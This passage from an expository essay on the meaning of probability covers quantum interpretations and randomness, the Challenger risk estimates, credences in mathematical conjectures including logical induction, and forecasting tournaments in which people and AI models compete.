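
The mathematics also has a gap. *On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem* (Landsman, 2015) gives a rigorous version of the proof, which needs extra technical assumptions. One is that if two quantum states are nearly the same, the probabilities given the hidden variables are nearly the same too. Quantum theory meets these conditions, but there is no obvious reason why a theory underlying it should. Landsman concludes that the theorem restricts what a more informative theory could be like but doesn't show that quantum theory is complete.

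*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) questions what counts as an extension. Hidden facts that nobody can access might determine every result without improving anyone's predictions. Facts that people could use to predict results better would probably show up as departures from quantum theory somewhere, and the theorem assumes there are no such departures.

Dhara and colleagues object that the argument is circular, because it assumes perfectly free settings to prove that some results are perfectly unpredictable. They avoid this by using an odd number of entangled particles, three or more, and letting the settings be almost entirely predictable, as long as every combination remains possible. They then extract a single bit from the results. Someone using quantum theory can guess this bit with a probability of 75 percent for three particles, 62.5 percent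 for five and 51.6 percent for eleven. They prove that no extra information could improve these odds unless it also allowed instantaneous messages, but the proof requires perfect equipment. With any noise, a local deterministic theory can reproduce the results if the settings are predictable enough, so real experiments such as the one at ETH have to assume a limit on how predictable the settings are.

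## Do the interpretations of quantum mechanics put the randomness in the world?

Bell tests allow determinism if we give up locality or freedom of choice, so physicists need other grounds for deciding whether quantum results are random. Their answer depends largely on how they interpret the theory. The main interpretations make the same or nearly the same predictions about experiments, but they disagree about what happens when nothing is being measured.

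One photon at a half-silvered mirror is enough to compare the interpretations. The mirror lets half the light through and reflects the rest, with a detector on each path. Each photon sets off exactly one detector, and each detector clicks in about half the trials. The photon's quantum state, or *wavefunction*, has an amplitude of 1/√2 for each path, and squaring this gives 1/2.

Physicists can remove the detectors and bring the two paths together at a second half-silvered mirror. If the paths have matching lengths, every photon comes out on the same side. Something must therefore depend on both paths, because if each photon had simply taken one path, unknown to us, the second mirror would again have sent it either way half the time. On the side where the photons come out, the two paths contribute amplitudes of 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1. On the other side, they contribute 1/2 and −1/2,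 which cancel.

Between measurements, the wavefunction changes according to the *Schrödinger equation*, which is deterministic. If the equation also governs the detectors, the final state contains a click in one detector *and* a click in the other. But people only see one click, a conflict known as the *measurement problem*.

### Copenhagen: no further fact

Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg dealt with the problem by separating the quantum system from the experimenter, who lives in the classical world. Gibney (2025) explains in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* that, in their view, the properties of an unobserved particle are unfixed, not just unknown. On this *Copenhagen interpretation*, the photon has no definite path until a detector clicks, and nothing fixes in advance which detector it will be. The world is then not deterministic, because two photons in the same state can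 set off different detectors in identical apparatus.

It is less clear what the 1/2 measures. If the wavefunction describes the photon itself, the 1/2 looks like a chance. If the wavefunction only summarises what people can say about future clicks, the 1/2 could be a credence, though no further knowledge could improve it. Both views are called Copenhagen. Critics also complain that the interpretation never defines what counts as a measurement. A detector is made of atoms, and it is hard to see why the Schrödinger equation should stop applying when there are enough of them.

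### Spontaneous collapse: chance in the law

In 1986, GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed a change to the Schrödinger equation. In their theory, the wavefunction of a particle of matter occasionally *collapses* to a small region at a random time, whether or not anyone is measuring anything. They suggested a region about 10^−7 metres wide and a rate of about 10^−16 collapses per second for each particle, or one every 300 million years. A single atom is therefore almost never affected. But a detector with 10^23 particles has about ten million collapses per second, and since its particles are entangled, one collapse is enough to leave the whole detector with a single result.

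Here the 1/2 is a chance in the strictest sense. Even someone who knew all the laws and the complete state of the photon, the mirror and the detectors could not predict the outcome with a probability better than 1/2, because the probability is part of the law itself.

Spontaneous collapse is a rival theory to quantum mechanics, so experiments can test it. Random collapses would constantly jostle charged particles, making matter emit faint X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, searched for these X-rays in four months of data from a dark-matter detector at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory that holds 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. They found no excess over known sources.

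In *continuous spontaneous localisation*, the best-studied successor to the 1986 theory, the amount of radiation depends on λ/r², where λ is the collapse rate and r is the length scale. The xenon data put this ratio below 0.0037 per second per square metre, at 95 percent confidence. The values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested give

10^−16 / (10^−7)² = 0.01,

so the experiment excludes them, for the first time. The new limit is about 135 times as strict as the previous best one from X-rays, but a collapse rate one third as high would still pass. For larger values of r, the best limits come from spacecraft. *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (2025) tightens them by looking for unexplained rotation as well as unexplained movement along a line.

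Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse. In their proposal, a superposition of an object in two places lasts for about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. Calculating E requires smearing each particle's mass over some distance R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. The natural choice for R₀ is the actual spread of an atomic nucleus in a crystal, about 5 × 10^−12 metres in cold germanium. In 2021 a search at Gran Sasso for this radiation showed that R₀ must be at least eleven times that, and XENONnT has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^−10 metres.

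Some people concluded that gravity does not cause collapse. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, reject this conclusion in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026). Diósi's equation for the collapse predicts the radiation, but Penrose gave only a lifetime and no equation, so his proposal predicts none. The limits also assume that the jostling is equally strong at all frequencies. If it fades at high frequencies, according to *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026), the xenon data require only that R₀ be larger than about 10^−14 metres, which would allow the natural choice again. Collapse theories survive, but their defenders have had to give up the simplest versions, and nobody has yet detected a spontaneous collapse.

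### Bohm: ignorance of positions

In the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction steers them. The standard version suits electrons better than photons, so imagine an electron at a barrier that passes half of what hits it. The electron's velocity at any place is

v = j / ρ,

where ρ is the square of the wavefunction's size there and j is the rate at which ρ flows past. In a simple one-dimensional model, an electron in the front half of the incoming wave gets through and one in the back half bounces off. The 1/2 measures our ignorance of where in the wave the electron was. When the paths reunite, the electron has taken only one of them, but the wave has taken both and steers it to the right side.

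This is close to what Laplace had in mind, except that in Bohm's theory nobody can ever know a particle's position well enough to predict results better than the Born rule does. Landsman (2022), in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic*, therefore finds the status of the probabilities puzzling. The particles really have positions, so the probabilities must express ignorance, yet they look objective because nobody can avoid that ignorance.

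The theory also has to explain why electrons start in the front half of the wave half the time. The law of motion guarantees that positions that match ρ at one time will continue to match it, but it doesn't guarantee that they ever matched it. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì answer that the Born rule holds for "typical" starting arrangements of the universe's particles, meaning the overwhelming majority.

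Landsman argues that this leaves the randomness unexplained, and that the theory is therefore not deterministic. His argument runs as follows:

- Repeat the experiment without end, writing 1 for "through" and 0 for "reflected". By the Born rule, the record is almost certain to be a random sequence, which for an endless record means that its first N digits never have a description much shorter than N digits, however large N is.
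- In Bohm's theory, each digit comes from two steps. A function h gives the particles' positions in each run, and a function g turns those positions into a result.
- The theory supplies g. If a deterministic theory supplied h as well, there would be a formula for the whole record.
- But Gregory Chaitin proved that even a very powerful mathematical theory can work out only finitely many digits of a random sequence.
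- So h must come from a source of randomness outside the theory.

On this view, Bohm's theory only moves the unexplained source of randomness from the measurement, where it is in the Copenhagen interpretation, to the selection of the particles' positions.

The argument shows that Bohm's theory cannot generate quantum randomness from its laws alone, but it is less successful against determinism in the usual sense. The baker's transformation is deterministic, yet it produces a random sequence from almost every starting point, because the point's position already contains every digit of the sequence. The starting state of a Bohmian universe could contain the results of future experiments in the same way. No formula would give those results, but a deterministic theory need not be computable. Landsman replies that Bohmians treat the starting state both as a single given fact and as a random draw.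 This is a fair objection to how they interpret the probabilities, but it doesn't bear on whether the future is fixed.

He also sees a way out, which is to treat the Born rule as an approximation. Antony Valentini, for example, thinks that particles settled into it over time, much as a gas settles into equilibrium. If so, there could be departures from the rule for physicists to find.

### Many worlds: both clicks occur

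Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the Schrödinger equation always holds and that the quantum state never collapses. In his account, the final state contains both clicks because both occur. The world splits into two *branches*, each with a copy of the physicist who hears one click. The whole state evolves deterministically, and no hidden position determines a single result.

This makes it hard to say what could have a probability of 1/2. Ridley (2025) distinguishes two problems in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*. The *incoherence problem* is how there can be any uncertainty when every outcome is certain to occur. The *quantitative problem* is why the probabilities should be squared amplitudes. For example, if a mirror lets two thirds of the light through, we need a reason to assign 2/3 and 1/3 to the two kinds of click rather than 1/2 to each.

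David Deutsch and later David Wallace answered by asking how a rational person would bet. Suppose Nadia, who believes in many worlds, can bet either that a photon will pass through a half-silvered mirror or that it will be reflected, and wins a dollar if she is right. After she collects any winnings, someone erases all traces of which way the photon went. Whichever bet she chose, the world now consists of two branches, each with amplitude 1/√2, and she has the dollar in only one of them. The two bets lead to the same physical state, so she should value them equally.

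For the mirror that lets two thirds of the light through, the amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). If someone in the "through" branch performs another experiment with two equally weighted results, that branch splits into two, each with amplitude √(1/3). There are now three equal branches, and Nadia has her dollar in two of them. If she doesn't care about the extra split, the bet was already worth two thirds of a dollar to her before it. The same method gives the squared amplitude in other cases.

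One objection is that Nadia might count branches, in which case the extra experiment raises the value of the bet from 1/2 to 2/3. Wallace answers that branches have no definite number, because ordinary interactions split them constantly and the total depends on how finely one divides them. This is a good reason not to count them. But the betting argument only covers how Nadia should act, and physicists also use frequencies as evidence for quantum theory. If she sends 1,000 photons through a half-silvered mirror, every one of them will get through in some branch, and her copy there will have strong evidence against the Born rule. We would like to say that she is unlikely to end up as that copy, but the betting argument doesn't establish what "unlikely" means here.

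Lev Vaidman and others look for the uncertainty after the split. In Vaidman's example, the experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and someone carries her to one of two rooms depending on which detector clicks. When she wakes, there is a copy of her in each room, and neither copy knows which room she is in until she opens her eyes. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* uses this to interpret the probability as ignorance. Each copy can assign a credence of 1/2 to being in each room, even if she knows the complete state of the universe.

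This deals with the incoherence problem, at least after the event. Before the event, she knows there will be a copy of her in each room, so she has nothing to be uncertain about. The quantitative problem also remains, because there are still two rooms with the two-thirds mirror. Ridley suggests that people should spread their credence evenly over the wavefunction, since some branches contain more of it than others. That gives the right numbers if we measure the amount by squared amplitude, but someone who doubts the Born rule will ask why we should. Jeffrey Barrett thinks many-worlds theorists have a special obligation to state their extra assumptions about probability, because the Schrödinger equation contains none.

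Vaidman calls probability an illusion on this view, but other defenders, such as Simon Saunders, think a branch's squared amplitude can play the role of a chance. It is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and if it should also guide credences, it meets most of Lewis's requirements for chance.

### QBism: the user's credence

For QBists, the 1/2 is the degree of belief of whoever is about to watch the detectors. The view developed from work by Caves, Fuchs and Schack. In *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, they treat quantum states as degrees of belief too, and even a probability of 1 is a degree of belief. On their view, someone may be certain that a photon polarised at 0° will pass a filter at 0°, but their certainty doesn't show that anything in the photon guarantees the result.

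The measurement problem then disappears, because the collapse is just a person updating her beliefs when she hears a click. But QBists still reject determinism. They agree with the Copenhagen interpretation that no hidden position of the photon determines the click in advance, and with de Finetti that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

QBists use the Born rule as an extra consistency requirement that connects a person's credences about one experiment with her credences about others. This makes it hard for them to explain why people who use the rule do so well. If a physicist assigned 0.9 to "through" at a half-silvered mirror and bet accordingly, she would lose money, and it seems natural to say that she was wrong about the mirror. A QBist can say that most people with her experience would not assign 0.9, but not that there was a correct probability.

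### What physicists think

In July 2025, the journal Nature published a survey of more than 1,100 researchers, mostly physicists. Nature had e-mailed over 15,000 people with recent papers involving quantum mechanics and invited attendees of a conference on the theory's centenary. The table gives Gibney's figures for the share who preferred each approach. The survey had no separate option for QBism, so the last row gives the share for all approaches in which quantum states represent only information.

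| Interpretation | Is the world deterministic? | What does the 1/2 measure? | Share in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | No | A chance, or the most anyone can know | 36% |
| Spontaneous collapse | No | A chance in the law | 4% |
| Bohm | Yes | Ignorance of positions | 7% |
| Many worlds | Yes, taken as a whole | The weight of a branch, or credence about one's own branch | 15% |
| QBism | No | The user's credence | 17% (all information-based approaches) |

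Only 24 percent of the respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while others considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. Among supporters of Copenhagen, 29 percent said the wavefunction is real and 63 percent said it is only information about probabilities. Just 20 percent of people who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory chose Copenhagen. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found a similar variety of views at every career stage.

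Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to, so the percentages are rough. Still, they make it hard to claim that physics has shown the world to be random. About a fifth of the respondents preferred a deterministic interpretation. Three quarters expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, and 58 percent thought that experiments would help decide between the interpretations, according to *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of Gibney's article.

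### Do coin tosses inherit quantum chance?

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability, including for coins and roulette wheels, can be traced back to quantum fluctuations. The photon's 1/2 could still be a chance if they are wrong about coins and roulette wheels.

Albrecht and Phillips begin with colliding balls. Quantum theory does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is a minimum uncertainty about how squarely two balls will meet. For billiard balls that travel a metre between collisions, this uncertainty is about 5 × 10^−17 metres, far smaller than a proton. But each collision multiplies it by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. For a radius of 2.9 centimetres, this factor is about 70.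 After eight collisions, the uncertainty is as large as the radius, and quantum theory no longer determines which ball gets hit next. Bumper cars would need 25 collisions. Molecules in air or water need less than one, so Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in air and water is quantum randomness.

They then follow this randomness through to a coin flip. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, probably because molecules jostle the channels that let charged particles into nerve cells. If the hand moves at 5 metres per second and the flip adds another 5, this variation changes the coin's time in the air by about 0.7 milliseconds. They calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to make it unpredictable which side lands up.

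That last step depends on a very fast coin. Albrecht and Phillips's figures imply a coin one centimetre wide that makes about 640 turns per second, whereas Diaconis measured about 38. At 38 turns per second, the same variation in timing changes the coin's rotation by less than 3 percent of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips admit they left out significant factors, and nerve noise presumably also affects how hard people flip. So the outcome of a toss may well be partly quantum in origin, but this calculation doesn't show that quantum noise is enough to make an ordinary toss come out either way.

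The general idea is more plausible than the coin example. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues that chaotic and turbulent systems constantly amplify small-scale indeterminacy to the everyday scale, not only when an isolated quantum event triggers something large. But both arguments need an indeterministic interpretation to show that everyday events are chancy. If Bohm is right, the fluctuations that reach the coin were fixed in advance, and if Everett is right, the coin lands heads in some branches and tails in others.

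Albrecht and Phillips say that a single counterexample would refute their claim. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can change. They reply that such a bet is fair only if nobody picked the digit with its value in mind, and that people rely on quantum noise, in a brain or a roulette wheel, to make the choice unrelated to the value. This reply works for a long series of bets. It is less convincing for someone who just has a credence of 1/10 that the millionth digit is a 7, but they exclude personal credences about theories from their claim and might exclude this one too.

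Höltgen doesn't discuss their paper, but he gives a reason to think that it would change little in practice. Nobody can calculate the quantum probability of heads, because that would require knowing the complete wavefunction of the coin and its surroundings and following an enormous number of interactions. The answer might also be very different from the 1/2 that people use successfully. For example, once a coin is in the air, its speed and spin may have made heads almost certain, so that the quantum probability is close to 1, while a spectator is still right to bet at even odds. This suggests that people don't usually mean a quantum chance when they talk about the probability of heads, although a coin toss may still involve quantum chances.

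### Jaynes's refusal

Edwin Jaynes, who named the mind projection fallacy, rejected physical chances even for photons. In *Clearing Up Mysteries* (Jaynes, 1989), he wrote that the literature of quantum theory was "saturated with the Mind Projection Fallacy", because physicists treated their own ignorance as indeterminacy in nature. He also worried that if physicists decide nothing makes one photon pass and another bounce off, they will stop looking for the cause.

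Bell's theorem is the main obstacle to this position. Jaynes thought Bell had confused inference with influence. If a bag holds one red ball and one black, and the second ball drawn is red, we can infer that the first was black, although the second draw did not affect the first. In the same way, we can learn about Bob's result from Alice's without any signal between them.

This is true, but Bell's bound doesn't depend on confusing the two. With ready-made lists, we could learn about one result from the other without any influence between them, and the average still could not exceed 2. *Clearing Up “Clearing Up Mysteries”* illustrates this with two computers that can share any program and data beforehand, but must then answer for Alice's and Bob's photons without communicating. Each receives a random bit that determines which measurement it simulates. No program can beat the bound in the long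 run, just as no betting system can beat a casino at roulette. The mathematician Richard Gill calculated how long a run one would need to bet safely against anyone who claims to have such a program.

So if Jaynes wants something to determine every click, he has to accept either influences that travel faster than light, as in Bohm's theory, or a link between the photons and the experimenters' choices. He could instead join the QBists, who agree with him that probabilities are only in people's minds, but then he would have to give up the search for a hidden cause.

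## What can a probability mean for something that happens once or is already settled?

The physicists at ETH Zurich ran their Bell test more than a billion times in nine hours, so they could compare quantum probabilities with observed frequencies, whatever those probabilities are. Nobody can make that comparison for a particular rocket launch, which happens only once, or for a mathematical conjecture, which has been true or false all along, yet people state probabilities for both.

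### The Space Shuttle before 1986

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. It was the Shuttle programme's 25th flight and its first loss. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers at NASA put the probability of losing the vehicle on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

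The first 24 flights could hardly have shown whose figure was right. If each flight had a 1 in 100 probability of ending in a loss, there was a 79 percent probability that all 24 would succeed, compared with 99.98 percent if the figure was 1 in 100,000. By Bayes's rule, 24 successes favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.27. The loss on the 25th flight then favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. Someone who began 99 percent sure of the managers' figure, and gave the other 1 percent to the engineers', would have ended up 89 percent sure that the engineers were right.

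With so little to count, NASA's range safety officer used all earlier solid-fuel rockets as a reference class. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

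*Challenger* also took off at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest earlier Shuttle launch had been at 53, so there were no earlier launches in such weather to count. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used records of seal damage on earlier flights, which NASA had before the launch, to estimate the probability that the booster rockets' seals would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees, compared with about 2 percent at 60.

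By the time the shuttle programme ended in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two vehicles. The probability of two or more losses was 39 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000. Even the engineers seem to have underestimated the risk of the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts reassessed the risk as about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 for the last ones. On these figures, the probability that the first 24 flights would all succeed was only 7 percent.

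An objectivist can make sense of most of this. The overall frequency of 1 in 67.5 is of little use because NASA kept changing the Shuttle. But a propensity theorist can say that each version had its own tendency to fail, which the engineers, the managers and the later analysts were all trying to estimate. A subjectivist can reply that when the analysts assigned a new number to flights that were long over, only their knowledge had changed. Both readings fit the Shuttle, so it helps to look at a case with no tendency to estimate.

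### Probabilities for mathematical truths

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. The output might depend on a coin toss you didn't see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which you haven't calculated. You would have to observe something in the world to resolve the first uncertainty, but you could resolve the second by thinking for long enough.

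Most people would give "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" a probability of 1/10. This can't be a propensity, since nothing produces the digit and π has no tendency to have a different one. If the statement has a chance at all, the chance is 0 or 1, whether or not nature is deterministic.

Frequencies do better at explaining what such probabilities mean, at least with digits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). He takes five consecutive digits of 2^1200, starting with the 201st, and adds the number they form to 1,000,000. About 7 percent of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before doing the calculation he would give his number a 7 percent probability of being prime. The result is 1,006,441, which is prime. Gowers justifies the 7 percent by treating his recipe as one of many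 similar ones. He could have started at the 130th digit, or used the digits of √2. But if he had used the *last* five digits of 2^1200, the number would have been even and could not have been prime. The 7 percent therefore depends on a reference class again, and someone has to judge which recipes belong to it.

The Riemann hypothesis belongs to no obvious class. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. This is equivalent to a claim about prime numbers, roughly that they stray from their average density no further than they would if someone had picked them at random.

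When Gowers wrote, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but there was plenty of evidence for it. Computers had checked the zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10^12 and found no exception. Mathematicians had also derived many surprising consequences from the hypothesis and then proved a good number of them without assuming it. But Andrew Odlyzko, who had calculated zeros near the 10^20th, thought the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that a very large counterexample would not be especially surprising. Gowers, "very much as a non-expert", gave the hypothesis at least a 90 percent chance of being true. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 63 forecasters answering *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* together gave "true" a 92 percent chance if the question is settled by 2100.

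On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

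The reasonable credence in the hypothesis thus rose from about 0.9 to 1 in a day, though nothing about the primes had changed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline, which says the proof of an even more general statement was finished on 16 November. So for four days Alpöge had reason to be certain of the hypothesis while everyone else still had reason to doubt it.

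### How evidence can support a conjecture

Mathematicians revise such credences roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes. Gowers gives an example from George Pólya. Suppose a conjecture A implies a statement B, and B turns out to be true. If A starts with a probability of 0.5, and B would have had a probability of only 0.05 if A were false, A's probability rises to 0.95. If B would have had a probability of 0.9 even if A were false, A's probability rises only to 0.53.

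Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes, shows the difference. Finding two primes that add up to 10,000,000 is weak evidence for it, because there are so many primes that some pair would probably add up to that number even if the conjecture were false. A model that treats the primes as random predicts very accurately how many pairs of primes add up to each even number. This is much stronger evidence, because it supports the model, and under the model the conjecture is almost certainly true.

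Numerical evidence can still mislead. The number e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925..., and its first twelve decimal places are all 9s, so anyone who stopped there would have bet that it was a whole number. This near miss has a reason, which comes from number theory. Gowers proposes a "no-miracle principle", which says that a surprising but natural mathematical statement is true only if it is true for a reason. On his view, calling such a statement "probably true" means that there is probably a reason for it.

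This describes well how mathematicians think, and it explains why they trust patterns in π. When Gowers wrote, 62.8 trillion digits were known. They show no bias, and it is hard to imagine a reason for a bias that begins only after them. But whether such a reason exists is as settled as whether the statement is true, so "probably" still has to describe what mathematicians know.

### Why coherence demands certainty

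A subjectivist therefore seems to have the best account of these numbers. Unfortunately, the usual rules for credences forbid them.

Kolmogorov's axioms give probability 1 to whatever holds in every possible case, which includes every mathematical truth. So a coherent person can't give a credence of 1/10 to the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, she has to be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, and if it is false, she has to give it a credence of 0.

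The betting argument has the same consequence. In 2023 someone with a credence of 0.9 in the Riemann hypothesis should have paid 10 cents for a ticket that would pay a dollar if it was false. If the hypothesis is true, that ticket loses in every possible world. Clara, who gave 0.6 both to rain and to no rain, could have discovered her mistake by adding two numbers, but avoiding this one would have required a proof that nobody had found in over 160 years. Only someone who knew every logical truth would be safe from such losses. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that a bookmaker can exploit a person by knowing a single logical fact that she doesn't.

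In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested relaxing the rule so that B has to be at least as probable as A only once the person has worked out that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but leaves open what her credences should be before then.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They kept the betting argument but limited the bookmakers. Their set-up has three parts:

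- A *deductive process* slowly proves theorems, adding a few to its list every day.
- A *market* gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1 dollar every day. A share pays a dollar if the statement is true, so the prices are the reasoner's credences.
- *Traders* are strategies for buying and selling shares at each day's prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. "Possible" means consistent with what the deductive process has proved so far. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no *efficient* trader can exploit the market. An efficient trader works out each day's trades in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as its square or cube. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

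A trader who already knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true could still make a few cents from a market that priced it at 90 cents, which de Finetti's rule would not allow. But the trader could not use an efficient method to keep finding such bargains forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet the criterion. Their program includes more and more possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can jump from buying to selling at an exact price.

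Under the criterion, the price of every statement must settle down. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 every time. Prices must also match long-run frequencies when nothing better is available. Suppose that sevens make up a tenth of the late digits of π and that there is no efficient way to predict them. If the market kept charging 20 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n grew, a trader who sold one share for each digit would take in 20 cents a share and pay out an average of about 10. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, so in the long run the criterion requires the probability of 1/10 that coherence ruled out.

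In the limit, the prices follow the ordinary rules of probability. They also stay above zero for any statement that the deductive process can never refute. Carnap's formula, by contrast, gave every law about infinitely many birds a probability of zero.

But these guarantees are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program "ultimately impractical" and have only poor bounds on how long it takes to learn anything. Changing the prices on finitely many days also doesn't affect whether the criterion is met, so a logical inductor could have priced the Riemann hypothesis at 1 cent or 99 cents on any particular day. The result shows that a reasoner who doesn't know all the consequences of her beliefs can still meet a demanding standard, but it doesn't settle whether Gowers should have said 90 percent or 70.

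### Testing one-off forecasts together

A single outcome can't settle that either. The engineers who said 1 in 100 were not wrong just because *Challenger* was lost. But forecasters usually make many forecasts, and we can test those together even if the events have nothing in common.

Suppose three people each forecast the same 20 one-off events, including an election, a merger and a court ruling. Eight of the first ten events happen, and two of the second ten. We can give each forecast a Brier score, here the squared difference between the person's credence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and average each person's scores.

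| Forecaster | Credence in each of the first ten | Credence in each of the second ten | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Karl | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Mona | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Vera has perfect *calibration* because half of the events she gave a probability of 0.5 happened. Karl does too, but his penalty is lower because he also distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Mona sorted the events as Karl did, but she was certain every time and was wrong four times out of 20.

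This test uses frequencies among one person's forecasts. The events need not come from the same physical set-up, or from any set-up involving chance, so the test works equally well for mathematical conjectures. Of the conjectures to which a mathematician gives 90 percent, about nine out of ten should turn out to be true.

Very small probabilities are harder to test, and the choice of scoring rule matters more for them. If the managers and the engineers had kept to their figures for all 135 Shuttle flights, the engineers' Brier penalties would add up to 1.97 and the managers' to 2.00, almost the same even though their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. The *logarithmic score*, also a proper scoring rule, gives a penalty of minus the natural logarithm of the credence in what happened. Under this rule the engineers' total is 10.5 and the managers' is 23.0, because each loss adds 4.6 to the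 engineers' total and 11.5 to the managers'.

### Forecasting tournaments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political forecasts in this way in the 1980s. By 2005 he had collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, who on average did little better than simple rules such as predicting no change. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world events, most of which would be settled within months. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won easily with a team of volunteers. The best 2 percent or so of its members, whom it called *superforecasters*, mostly stayed ahead from one year to the next, so their results were not just luck.

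AI systems entered such contests later. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests people and language models on the same kinds of questions about future events. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The leading models had already overtaken the general public. The institute calculated that if they kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up with the superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a margin of error from late 2025 to early 2028.

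Metaculus and Claude both made poor forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis. People on Metaculus were right to think it was probably true, but they expected to wait much longer for a proof. According to Mowshowitz, the site's forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had still been in the 2040s in July. (Some forecasters don't update often, so their real expectations may have been somewhat earlier.) Asked for the probability of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called anything over 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It recognised afterwards that its worst mistake was to overlook that the question was itself evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof when one may already exist.

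One bad miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's overall calibration. But it does show a limit of judging forecasters by their past scores, because a good record on elections and wars is only indirect evidence of how well someone can forecast a kind of event that has hardly ever happened.

### Uncertainty without a number

Some economists have denied that every uncertainty can be given a numerical probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished between *risk*, which people can measure using symmetry or records, and *uncertainty*, which they can't measure. He thought a business decision is usually too unlike any other for a meaningful count of similar cases. Keynes wrote in 1937 that "we simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time.

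A subjectivist can reply that a person still has to decide whether to buy copper, and that her choices will reveal a credence whether or not she can justify it. But in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that don't reveal a credence.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and you can choose between two bets:

- $100 if it is red
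- $100 if it is black

Most people choose red. Then you get another choice:

- $100 if it is red or yellow
- $100 if it is black or yellow

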